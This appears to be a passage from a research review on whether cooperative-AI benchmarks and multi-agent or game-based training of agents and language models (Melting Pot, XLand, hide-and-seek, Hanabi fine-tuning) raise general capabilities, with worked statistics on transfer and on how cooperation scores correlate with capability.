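Other researchers have kept closer to the original protocol. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents on six of the substrates and evaluates them with teammates that have pretrained policies. An experiment in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) used four games, chosen by how much earlier models' scores had varied on them. Three papers are too few to show how common it is to drop the held-out tests, but CoDreamer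 shows that researchers can easily do so once the games are public.

The original setup all but rules out improving agents' general capabilities through training. Leibo and colleagues note that a policy cannot transfer from one substrate to another, because the observations and actions may differ. A model that accepts any image and any instruction would not have this limitation, and the open games would provide plenty of training material. None of these papers reports training such a model and testing it on unrelated work.

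Held-out bots would do little to prevent this kind of transfer. They stop a developer from raising the score by memorising particular partners, which makes the score more trustworthy. They also reward methods that cope well with new situations, which are the most likely to be useful elsewhere.

### The 2023 contest

In 2023, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation sponsored a public contest on Melting Pot. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes the contest's purpose as differential progress, which meant advancing skills that help cooperation more than they help general capability, "to the extent that this is possible". The organisers chose this aim because an agent that can credibly commit to a peace agreement can also credibly commit to a threat. They defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote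 social welfare, across many environments and with many other agents.

The contest used Clean Up, the prisoner's dilemma, Allelopathic Harvest and Territory. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players prefer berries of different colours, but the berries ripen fastest if everyone plants the same colour. In Territory, nine players start in separate rooms and can either live peacefully or break through the walls and seize their neighbours' resources.

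More than 600 people in over 100 teams took part in the contest. In the first phase, 73 teams submitted agents for 22 public scenarios, and 8 beat the best baseline from "Melting Pot 2.0". The organisers then made 51 held-out scenarios. For ten days, teams could submit agents to 12 of these, see their scores and revise them. In the final evaluation, 23 teams chose up to three of their existing submissions to be tested on all 51 scenarios, and 8 of the 23 beat the best baseline.

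Beating that baseline was only a modest achievement because nobody had tuned it carefully, yet 15 finalists failed to do so. The final test was also less strict than the original protocol. Teams could use the public scenarios however they liked, the held-out scenarios resembled the public ones, and teams had already received feedback on nearly a quarter of the final set during the practice phase.

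The eight successful teams used methods including reward shaping, cooperative reinforcement learning, and imitation combined with reinforcement learning. Some relied on hard-coded rules. Someone who understands Clean Up has to write the rules for playing it, and the resulting program can do nothing else. Teams could therefore raise their scores without making any agent more generally capable. This is reassuring if the concern is that the contest advances general capabilities as a side effect, but it also means the contest did not reliably reward the adaptable cooperation its organisers wanted.

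The score is part of the difficulty, because it still counted only the focal agents' rewards. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the focal agents' rewards with the background bots' rewards for the top twelve teams and argues for additional measures. *Beyond the high score* (2025) tries to replace the single number with a profile of each submission's cooperative abilities, estimated from the scores and the demands of each scenario.

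The contest did bring people to the subject, as the effort route requires. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* page lists engaging the wider research community among the contest's aims, and Trivedi and colleagues report that some participants were new to the area. However, the prizes totaled $10,000, with up to $50,000 of computing for teams that lacked resources or came from underrepresented groups. These sums may matter to a small academic field but are negligible compared with what AI companies spend on training.

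### Language-model agents and prizes that reward spite

The next contest, held with the NeurIPS conference in 2024, replaced pixels with text. Its agents interacted through language in a simulation environment called Concordia. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could find opportunities for mutual gain with unfamiliar partners, in situations ranging from negotiation to collective action. It found significant gaps in the agents' capabilities, though results from 2024 are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

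Concordia has more potential for capability externalities than Melting Pot, because a language model's score can depend on all its other abilities, and practice at negotiation could be useful well beyond the simulation. Testing with unfamiliar partners does not show how much of a score comes from cooperative skill. A cleaner comparison would use the same language model in a specially designed agent and a plain one, and measure how far the first outscores the second.

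How a contest awards prizes can also affect which skills people develop. In July 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation published *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, a post by Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. It discusses tournaments in which entries play one another and the top-ranked entries win. If a player can secretly remove 100 points from an opponent's score without changing its own, doing so may push a rival down the ranking. A contestant might even give up a few points for the chance. A contest meant to encourage cooperation would then reward people for building agents that harm others.

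Oesterheld proposes splitting the entrants into two groups. Each entry plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so it gains nothing by hurting an opponent. Each entry then meets about half as many opponents, however, so its score is less precise. Outsiders could also restore the incentive to hurt opponents by combining the two rankings and declaring an overall winner. He suspects that spite matters little in simple prisoner's dilemma tournaments, which offer few ways to hurt an opponent without giving up much of one's own score, but he expects complex games to offer more.

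The 2023 Melting Pot contest avoided this problem because teams played against the organisers' bots and could not lower one another's scores. But the ranking did not account for what happened to the bots, so harming them did not lower a team's score unless it also reduced the rewards of the team's own agents.

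## Hide-and-seek and XLand: multi-agent worlds built to train general agents

DeepMind designed Melting Pot mainly as a test. Other, more ambitious multi-agent projects have aimed to make agents generally capable by training them among other agents. These projects offer the best case in reinforcement learning for this kind of training, because general capability is their purpose.

### Other learners as a source of problems

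*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) begins with a single player who places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the grid, and after finding it, the player has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent with white stones turns the task into Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years.

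On this view, an agent becomes only as clever as its environment requires. Building ever harder environments takes researchers so much work that it has become a bottleneck, known as the "problem problem". Other learning agents could supply the problems instead. When one player changes strategy, the other's best response changes, and the second player has to learn how to carry it out. Once it does, the first player faces a new problem. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting sequence of challenges an autocurriculum.

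Leibo and colleagues argue that cooperation, like competition, can produce autocurricula. If a group shares a pasture, each member gains by overgrazing it. The group can agree to punish overgrazers, but punishing people is a burden, so everyone would prefer to leave it to someone else. Solving that problem takes another rule, which someone must also enforce. The evidence for this is thinner than for competition, where they can point to programs that reached expert level or better at backgammon, chess and Go by playing themselves. For cooperation, they rely mostly on biology and social science, along with a few simulations in which agents learned to punish those who overused a shared resource.

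They also doubt that autocurricula are enough by themselves, and they answer "Perhaps not" to the question of whether autocurricula will generate enough variety. In rock-paper-scissors, players can cycle through the same three strategies forever without learning anything new. Agents that forget old strategies can fall into similar cycles in richer games, so successful self-play programs usually practise against many earlier versions of themselves.

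### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI, 2019) tested the idea in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place. Each hider earns 1 point when all the hiders are out of sight and loses 1 point when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers' rewards are the reverse. The seekers cannot move for the first 40 per cent of the game. Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

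The agents went through six strategies. At first they ran and chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build forts from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort, because the simulator let agents push themselves along while holding the box beneath them. The hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter.

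The agents, trained with PPO, needed 31.7 billion frames of experience to reach the fourth strategy, and runs with a quarter of the usual batch size never converged. They also needed a value function that could see the whole game during training, a feature MAPPO took from multi-agent research. Without it, they did not get beyond the third strategy with the same amount of compute. Multi-agent methods therefore made a real contribution here, though only to training agents for a multi-agent game.

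To test whether the skills were useful elsewhere, Baker and colleagues trained the agents further on five new tasks. They compared these agents with ones that started from scratch and ones that had first practised exploring, with rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations.

| Task | Result for agents trained on hide-and-seek |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both comparison agents |
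| Discover the order in which four boxes must be locked | Slightly better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as training from scratch, but slightly slower to learn |
| Remember how many boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than the exploring agent |

The shelter result is surprising because the hiders had spent hundreds of millions of games building shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse easily. They also tested agents saved at each of the six stages. Later agents were better at returning to their starting point, improving by 20 per cent from the first stage to the last. But on the two building tasks, agents saved before any tool use did about as well as later ones. All five tasks used the same objects, senses and controls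 as hide-and-seek, so even this modest transfer was to tasks similar to the original game.

### A generator of games

XLand, a three-dimensional world from DeepMind, varies the game as well as the players. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a landscape with objects, a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players. Goals combine simple conditions such as "hold a purple sphere" or "see the opponent". About 200 such conditions yield more than 10³⁷ different two-player games.

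The same system can express teamwork and conflict. The cooperativeness of a game is

(situations in which every player is rewarded) / (situations in which at least one player is rewarded),

where a situation is a combination of true and false conditions. Two players with the same goal have a game with a cooperativeness of 1, while hide-and-seek has 0. Suppose one player must hold a yellow sphere and the other must stand near a yellow pyramid. At least one player succeeds in three situations and both succeed in one of them, so the value is 1/3.

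Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from, so the training system keeps a task only if the agent rarely scores highly on it but reliably does better than random movement. The selection changes as the agent improves. Stooke and colleagues combined this with population-based training, which the first Overcooked experiments also used, and repeated the process for five generations. The best agent of each generation helped train the next and joined the pool of other players.

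The test set, which the researchers kept out of training, had 1,678 combinations of landscape and game, each with seven sets of co-players. Because some games offer far more reward than others, the researchers divided an agent's score on each game by the best score that a fixed collection of earlier agents could achieve. They then looked at the whole distribution, so that high scores on a few games could not hide failure on many others. The final agent earned some reward on every task that a person could solve. It scored 82 per cent of that best score at the 10th percentile and 112 per cent at the median.

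The XLand agent could also play versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag without having trained on them. On a selection of hand-made tasks, it earned about 39 per cent of the theoretical maximum reward without practice and 77 per cent after half an hour of further training. An agent trained from scratch for half an hour earned 9 per cent. This is much stronger transfer than in the hide-and-seek study, but the agent trained from scratch lacked billions of steps of earlier experience. The comparison shows that the earlier training helped, but not whether the presence of other players contributed.

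The agent failed when it needed to build several ramps in a row, and it could not lead a following player to a particular floor until it had extra training on that task. Every task used the same controls and the same kind of physics, so "generally capable" here means capable across games in XLand.

### Learning a new task within minutes

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) extended XLand with rules that change objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might vanish when they come close together, leaving a purple cube. Some rules are hidden, so a player has to experiment. Its agent, AdA, gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones, although its network doesn't change after training. On 30 hand-made tasks, AdA improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as people did.

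This is the most impressive evidence of generality in the three projects, and it comes from a version of AdA trained only on single-player tasks. The Adaptive Agents Team trained a separate agent on a mix of solo tasks and tasks in which two players shared a goal. On 216 shared tasks that one player could have solved alone, two copies of this agent outscored one copy paired with a partner that moved at random. The team concludes that the copies divided the work. The result shows that AdA can learn to cooperate on a new task, but it doesn't show that practicing cooperation made AdA better at anything else.

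### Cooperation, competition, variety and scale

All three projects combine several possible causes of general skill. Hide-and-seek includes cooperation within teams, competition between them, randomly arranged rooms and a huge amount of practice. XLand adds a vast range of goals and a system for choosing among them.

The researchers did remove some of these ingredients to measure their effects. In XLand, dropping the automatic choice of tasks reduced the score at the 10th percentile by about 65 per cent. Dropping population-based training reduced it by about 20 per cent, and using a simpler network reduced it by roughly another 30. In AdA's single-player experiments, performance improved with a larger network, a longer memory, better task selection and a pool of 25 billion training tasks instead of 200 million. None of these experiments compares training with and without cooperative games.

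AdA comes close to providing the comparison, since the team trained both a solo agent and a partly cooperative one. But the cooperative agent had 533 million parameters and trained for 70 billion steps, while the solo agent had 353 million parameters and trained for 100 billion steps. The team also tested them on different sets of tasks.

An appendix to the hide-and-seek study comes closest to a controlled comparison of games with and without teammates. When one hider played one seeker, the agents still went through all six strategies, so competition was enough to produce them. In a version without walls, games with one to three agents a side produced four strategies, while one-against-one games produced only two. Teammates may have helped there, but the number of players also varied from game to game, and Baker and colleagues present the experiment as a test of that variation.

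Other evidence also suggests that competition contributes more than cooperation to general ability. XLand's training system selected increasingly competitive games in later generations, and the final agent's lead over earlier agents was largest in competitive games. Cooperation appeared to be more a result of training than a cause of the agent's improvement. In a version of the game of chicken, where each player can either cooperate or try to dominate, the agent cooperated more with copies of itself as training went on, but tried to dominate its earlier, weaker versions more often.

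### Self-play with language models

The Adaptive Agents Team hoped that agents like AdA would become the usual starting point for useful control tasks. Since 2023, general agents have instead come mainly from language models pretrained on text. Pretraining supplies much of the variety that XLand had to generate, and a language model can attempt a game, a mathematics problem and a programming job, all as text. Researchers can therefore easily test transfer between unrelated tasks, which hide-and-seek agents could not attempt.

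Researchers have revived autocurricula for these models. *SPIRAL* (2025), the self-play method, reports gains of up to 10 per cent on academic reasoning tests without training on such problems. It attributes the gains to habits, such as working through cases and calculating expected values, that carry over from the games to mathematics. But the training is fragile. Without a correction for each role's usual performance in the game, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning after 200 steps.

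Training to win a game can also teach a model habits that don't help elsewhere. *Stratagem* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns "King beats Queen", which helps only in a particular card game. It therefore gives more weight to games in which the model's reasoning looks transferable, and it reports gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming. *Search Self-play* (2025) trains a model both to set problems and to solve them, using retrieved information to check the answers. This is close to the original autocurriculum, since the problems can get harder as the solver improves. *GameSmith* (2026) addresses the supply of problems more directly by synthesising new games for self-play.

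This work makes the general thesis more credible than it was in 2019, because the reported gains reach beyond the games. It offers much less support for the claim that cooperation is responsible, because *SPIRAL* and *GameSmith* both use purely competitive games. A pretrained model already has considerable mathematical ability, so playing games may draw out that ability more than it creates new ability.

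### Tests and training environments

The transfer in XLand came from training, in which experience and rewards from a constantly renewed supply of tasks changed the agent's policy. Running the finished agent on the 11,746 test tasks measured its ability without improving it. If developers use a cooperation benchmark only as a test, it therefore cannot raise capability through training, although its scores can still influence what they build.

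That influence can be quite direct. XLand's training system repeatedly scored its agents on separate validation tasks, which they never learned from, and replaced weaker agents with copies of the ones that did best. A company that tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best cooperation score would be using the benchmark similarly. If the score partly reflects general ability, this selection would favour the more capable versions.

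A small benchmark is also a poor training environment for an agent that starts from scratch. AdA generalised better when trained on 25 billion tasks than on 200 million, and the difference was greater for the larger network. The original Overcooked benchmark has five kitchens. But other researchers can easily turn a benchmark into a training environment if it has a public simulator and automatic scoring, even if its designers meant it only as a test. Jha and colleagues did this by writing a generator for new kitchens, and Melting Pot's rules already allow any method of training in its games.

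Pretrained language models may need far fewer tasks because they start with so much general knowledge, so even a single cooperative game might produce some transfer. Researchers have tested this by fine-tuning a language model on Hanabi.

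## Training a language model on Hanabi

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether training a language model on Hanabi improves its performance on other tasks. They measured how well 17 language models play the game, trained a small model on records of those games, and compared it with the original on four other tests.

### How well language models play

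Copies of one model filled every seat, in teams of two to five. Each model played ten games at every team size, always with the same ten shuffles of the deck, and a team that lost all its lives kept its points. Ramesh and colleagues also varied how much help the prompt gave. They named the three versions after characters in the Sherlock Holmes stories:

- Watson gives the state of the game and the hints that players have received.
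- Sherlock adds strategy advice, an instruction to estimate probabilities, and a list, computed by the game software, of what each card could still be.
- Mycroft has no such list. The model writes its own notes on what every player knows, gets them back on its next turn and has to update them.

Suppose Ben has learned from a hint that only his second card is red. The Watson prompt repeats that the second card is red. The Sherlock prompt also rules out red for his other cards. Under Mycroft, Ben has to draw that conclusion himself, write it down, and keep track of his cards as they change position.

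Under Watson, models that reason at length before answering generally scored above 13 points, and the others below 10. The Sherlock prompt generally helped the reasoning models, and the best of them averaged 15 to 18 points, depending on team size. The same prompt lowered the scores of all but one of the other models, which could follow simple rules but did badly when they had to calculate probabilities. The reasoning models scored lower under Mycroft, where they kept their own notes, than under Sherlock. On average, o3 lost 1.2 points, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 3.7.

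These scores are well below those of specialised agents. SPARTA averaged more than 23 points, and R3D2 scored at least 20 with two to four players and about 18 with five. Ramesh and colleagues also compared the models with people, using the results of 80,699 games logged on the website BoardGameGeek. The best models played at about the level of the bottom quarter of those games. People who log their games are probably keener than the average player, so the models may compare better with casual players.

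Mixed teams did reasonably well with the one pair of models tested. Replacing one o4-mini player with the stronger Grok-3-mini raised the team's score by about 1.7 points, to between the scores of the two unmixed teams. Ramesh and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learners that fail with unfamiliar partners, but the contrast is partly out of date. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026) report that recent specialised agents achieve near-perfect Hanabi scores with partners from separate training runs, and propose a new benchmark for that reason.

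The language models in the evaluation are old too, released in 2024 and the first half of 2025. A workshop version of the study, *Are LLMs Generalist Hanabi Agents?*, had already tested 13 models in 2025. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the models of late 2026 play the full game.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tests newer models on a smaller game, the cat-or-dog game from the work on off-belief learning, in which Alice can signal with a light or pay to let Bob see the animal. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro noted that any code would be arbitrary but still used the light to mean a cat. Its partner, GPT-5.2, took it to mean a dog. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually paid, which is the safe strategy. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 pay more often. GPT-5.6 Sol paid far less often than the older GPT-5.2, so newer models won't necessarily choose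 conventions more sensibly, even though they may well be better at tracking cards in Hanabi.

### Learning from o3's ratings

The evaluation produced two public datasets. HanabiLogs contains 1,520 games, with the prompts the models received and their responses. HanabiRewards contains 560 games, with a rating from −1 to 1 for every legal move at each turn. According to the paper, a language model acting as judge assigned the ratings. For the training experiment, the judge was o3, which had also played the recorded games.

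Ramesh and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model that does not reason at length before answering. Before training, it made basic errors about the game. In one opening position, it labeled every card unplayable because no stack had been started, though any 1 can start a stack. It also labeled a hint redundant because, it wrongly stated, its teammate already knew her own cards.

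The first method was supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to reproduce recorded answers from o3 and Grok-3-mini. This raised the average score by only about 1 point. The model learned to give hints about 1s early and to play those cards. It also became overconfident, and some of its larger teams lost all their lives early.

Reinforcement learning worked much better. It used about 6,000 recorded positions from o3's games and GRPO, the relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same prompt. For each position, the model wrote 16 answers, each ending in a move, and every answer received o3's rating of its move as the reward. In the version used here, the advantage of answer i starts as

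Aᵢ = rᵢ − (average reward of the other 15 answers),

and the training program then rescales the advantages across the whole batch.

With four answers instead of 16, the ratings might be 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5. Each answer's advantage is its rating minus the average of the other three. The best two each get 0.9 − 0.17 = 0.73, the third gets 0.1 − 0.43 = −0.33, and the last gets −0.5 − 0.63 = −1.13. Training makes the best two answers more likely and the other two less likely, including the third, whose rating is positive but below the average of the others. If all the answers give the same move, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that position.

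The model trained on recorded positions, so it never saw a teammate respond to its moves. It learned which moves o3 considered good, and anything it learned about cooperation had to come from o3's positions and ratings.

Ramesh and colleagues report in their conference slides that the training raised the model's average from 4.8 to 12.3 points under Sherlock and from 1.7 to 8.3 under Mycroft. The tests used 20 games per prompt, with shuffles absent from the training data. The trained model finished about 3 points behind o4-mini and, under Sherlock, 4.2 points ahead of GPT-4.1, the best of the models that don't reason at length.

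For comparison, MAPPO agents trained on 64,000 games at each team size averaged at most 6.39 points over any stretch of training. The language model learned from records of only 160 games, about 1,600 times less data, but that count excludes the text Qwen had already trained on and the knowledge o3 drew on to rate the moves. MAPPO also scores more than 23 points with enough training, as the comparison on four benchmarks showed.

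### Which gains exceed the noise

The four other tests include another cooperative game, the Group Guessing Game, in which ten agents each propose a number and the total must match a hidden target within 50 rounds. Agents don't see one another's guesses or know the size of the group, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten respond to "too high" by making a large cut, they overshoot. EventQA consists of multiple-choice questions about events in long texts, IFBench measures whether a model follows precise instructions, and AIME 2025 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

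A model can score higher on a second test by luck. The usual measure of that luck is the standard error of the difference between two percentages,

SE = 100 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, written as fractions, and n is the number of games or questions for each model. If training had made no difference, a gap of more than two standard errors would occur about one time in 20.

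The standard errors below come from this formula. For EventQA, the calculation assumes 500 questions per length, which is consistent with the scores all being multiples of 0.2. "Average" is the success rate over ten attempts at every problem, and "Pass@10" is the share of problems solved in at least one of those attempts.

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Gain (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
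| Group guessing, first 200 games | 61.0 | 73.0 | 12.0 | 4.7 |
| Group guessing, second 200 games | 60.5 | 71.5 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| EventQA, 64,000 tokens | 84.0 | 85.6 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| EventQA, 128,000 tokens | 62.6 | 66.8 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| EventQA, 800,000 tokens | 37.2 | 43.6 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| IFBench, average | 30.9 | 31.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| IFBench, Pass@10 | 42.9 | 44.6 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| AIME 2025, average | 48.7 | 50.0 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
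| AIME 2025, Pass@10 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 0.0 | 11.4 |

The improvement in group guessing is very unlikely to be luck. Each gain is more than two standard errors, and the combined gain is about 3.5 standard errors if all the games are independent. But group guessing is also a cooperative game, so the clearest result is transfer from one cooperative task to another. The improvement may also reflect a more general skill, such as making smaller adjustments as the total gets closer to the target.

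The EventQA result is less clear. The gain on the longest texts is just over two standard errors, but even if training had no effect, three independent comparisons would have about a 14 per cent chance of producing at least one gap that large. The average gain across the three lengths is 4.1 points with a standard error of 1.6, which is fairly good evidence if the questions differ at each length. If the same questions recur, the standard error could be as high as 2.8 and the evidence much weaker. Comparing the two models' answers question by question would give a more reliable estimate.

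Ramesh and colleagues interpret the EventQA gains as better reasoning about time, learned from keeping notes on a changing game. The larger gains on longer texts fit that explanation, but the untrained model also had more room to improve there. Both models read only passages selected by a keyword search, not the full text, so the trained model must have become better at using those passages. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (2025), which introduced EventQA, classifies it as a test of accurate retrieval.

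The IFBench and AIME gains are within the noise. The Pass@10 gain on IFBench amounts to five more prompts out of 294, and the average gain on AIME to four more correct attempts out of 300. The training may still have affected mathematics, since AIME's 30 questions are too few to detect a small gain reliably. For a model that gets about half the questions right, an experiment would need nearly 10,000 independent questions per model to detect a 2-point gain four times out of five, or fewer if it compared answers question by question.

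These calculations account only for chance variation in the test scores. The results come from one trained model, and a second training run with a different random seed might produce a better or worse one. The results therefore support a narrow form of the training route. Training on Hanabi improved the model's performance on another cooperative task and perhaps its use of long texts, but there is no clear evidence that it improved instruction following or mathematics.

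### Cooperation, distillation or any game at all

Even a clear gain would not show that learning to cooperate caused it, because the training also gave the model practice in reading long structured prompts, comparing options and following a strict answer format. A suitable control would train a second copy on o3's ratings of moves in a single-player game, with the same number of examples and the same format.

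Training a small model on a stronger model's outputs or judgements, known as distillation, often passes on some of the stronger model's ability. Here o3 supplied both the positions and the rewards. To separate o3's contribution from the game's, researchers could train another copy of the small model on the points its team scores.

Starting with a larger model would also help, because the small model initially misread basic rules and so could gain from any practice that made it read prompts more carefully. A model that already understands Hanabi might gain much less. The small model's answers grew longer as its scores under Mycroft improved, and longer reasoning could also help with other tasks. It should have helped with mathematics, but the AIME test is too small to show whether it did.

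In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) come closer to a controlled comparison by training separate copies of Qwen3-4B on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a simplified poker game) and Mini Hanabi. Each copy learned by playing with itself, and in Mini Hanabi both players earned a point for each correctly placed card. No stronger model rated the moves, so distillation cannot explain any improvement.

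The researchers then gave each copy seven tests of mathematics and general knowledge to take alone. The untrained model averaged 60.7 per cent. Training on Mini Hanabi, which is cooperative, raised the average to 62.1. Training on poker raised it to 61.4 and noughts and crosses to 63.5, so the cooperative game did no better than the two competitive ones as a group.

Nearly all of the Hanabi gain came from one test, the algebra problems in AQUA, where the score rose from 39.8 to 48.0 per cent. The two competitive games produced similar gains on AQUA. The untrained model had scored 80.7 per cent on the same test as part of a debating team, so its low score when working alone may have reflected how it presented its answers more than its ability at algebra. On the small AIME and AMC mathematics tests, the Hanabi-trained model solved two more problems on one and two fewer on the other. Differences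 of one or two points between the games' averages are therefore weak evidence that any one game is better training than the others.

Tests with teams of agents give some support to the idea that cooperation is a separate skill. Yuan and colleagues also placed the trained models in two systems that use several agents to solve such problems. Models trained on competitive games did best in the system where agents debate, and the Hanabi-trained model did best in the one where they work together. Cooperative training could improve teams of agents even if it added little to what each agent can do alone.

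Competitive games have produced larger gains on general tests. In *SPIRAL*, self-play on three competitive games raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only had its initial training on text, from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent across eight reasoning tests. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4 per cent. Models that had already had further training gained much less, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improving by 2.0 points and a DeepSeek model already trained to reason by 1.4. The model that Ramesh and colleagues used had also already had further training, so probably no one should have expected it to gain more than one or two points in mathematics.

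Other findings suggest that competition may not be necessary either. *SPIRAL* attributes much of its success to opponents that improve along with the learner, since training against a fixed opponent stalled once the model learned to exploit it. But imitating 25,000 expert games, without an opponent, achieved more than half of the full gain, raising Qwen3-4B-Base to 39.7 per cent. The paper also cites ViGaL, a system that improved at mathematics by training on single-player visual games. If cooperative, competitive and solitary games can all improve reasoning, the likely cause is something they share, such as practice at working through options and getting feedback on the result.

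The *SPIRAL* paper leaves cooperative games for future work but lists the Cooperative AI Foundation among its funders. Money meant for cooperation research can therefore support work on general reasoning that uses no cooperative benchmark. The foundation was one of many supporters, so the work might have happened without its grant.

In their impact statement, Ramesh and colleagues present general transfer as a benefit, suggesting that games of this kind could be a "safer, sandbox-based approach to developing robust, general-purpose reasoning capabilities". They cite generalisation to temporal and mathematical reasoning, although the gain in mathematics was only those four extra correct attempts. They also acknowledge that a better ability to model other people's beliefs could help with manipulation. Their suggestion is evidence of the effort route because it encourages others to use cooperative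 games for general training, which the public datasets make easy to try. The missing control would also be easy to run, since their reinforcement learning used a single machine with eight graphics chips.

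## Whether cooperation scores track general ability in language models

The Hanabi experiments compared a model before and after training. Testing whether cooperation scores track general ability requires comparing many finished models, to see if those that do best on general tests also cooperate best.

### A single score for general ability

Ren and colleagues start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each capability test. They rescale every column to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no test counts for more just because its scores are more spread out. They then look for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from one model to another. The weights make up the first principal component, and model i's capability score is

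Cᵢ = Σ wⱼ · Bᵢⱼ, summed over the tests j,

where Bᵢⱼ is the model's score on test j, rescaled so that every test has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and wⱼ is the test's weight in the first principal component. The squares of the weights add up to 1. The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation. If there are no ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between model i's rank by capability and its rank by safety score, and n is the number of models. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

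The table below applies the method to five invented models, with two capability tests and two cooperation tests.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Capability score | Card game | Sharing task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | −2.06 | 10 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 50 | −0.50 | 30 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 40 | −0.35 | 20 | 10 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 0.85 | 40 | 30 |
| E | 70 | 80 | 2.06 | 50 | 60 |

Because there are only two tests and their scores rise together, both weights are 1/√2. Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below the mean in maths and 1.50 below in coding, so its capability score is (−1.41 − 1.50)/√2 = −2.06. Capability scores account for 96 per cent of the variation in the two tests, because the tests put the models in nearly the same order. The card-game ranking differs from the capability ranking only in the order of B and C, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/120 = 0.9. For the sharing task, the squared differences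 in rank add up to 22, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 22)/120 = −0.1. A developer who wanted a better card-game score could build something like model E, but that would be a poor guide for the sharing task, where the best model is B.

The models that Ren and colleagues tested, such as Llama 3 70B, are long out of date. Among them, the rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, had a correlation of 62.1 per cent with the capability score and 61.5 per cent with the amount of computation used in training. For comparison, American students' mathematics scores on two college admission tests, the SAT and the ACT, have a correlation of 81.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would correlate with capability, and recommended reporting this correlation for every new benchmark.

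A single component still dominates the scores of newer models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that it accounts for 79.4 per cent of the variation among recent frontier models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds 75 per cent using a related method with 156 models and ten tests, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds 90 per cent using 19 models and only five tests. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the first component captures only about half of the variation in a larger collection of scores with more gaps. These shares depend on which tests and models the researchers include. Epoch AI also warns that correlations are higher in collections spanning many years, since models built years apart differ on almost any task.

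Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, come closest to repeating the comparison with safety tests. They ran four tests of agent safety on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and measured general ability with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The results depended heavily on the scoring rule. In one test, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. Accuracy averaged over the safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. The share of safe records that a model recognised as safe, calculated from the same answers, had a correlation of only 0.16.

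The number of models mattered just as much. With seven models, this second R-Judge score seemed to trade off against a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks (correlation −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Most comparisons of language models on cooperation benchmarks include barely more than seven models.

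### Sharing information at no cost

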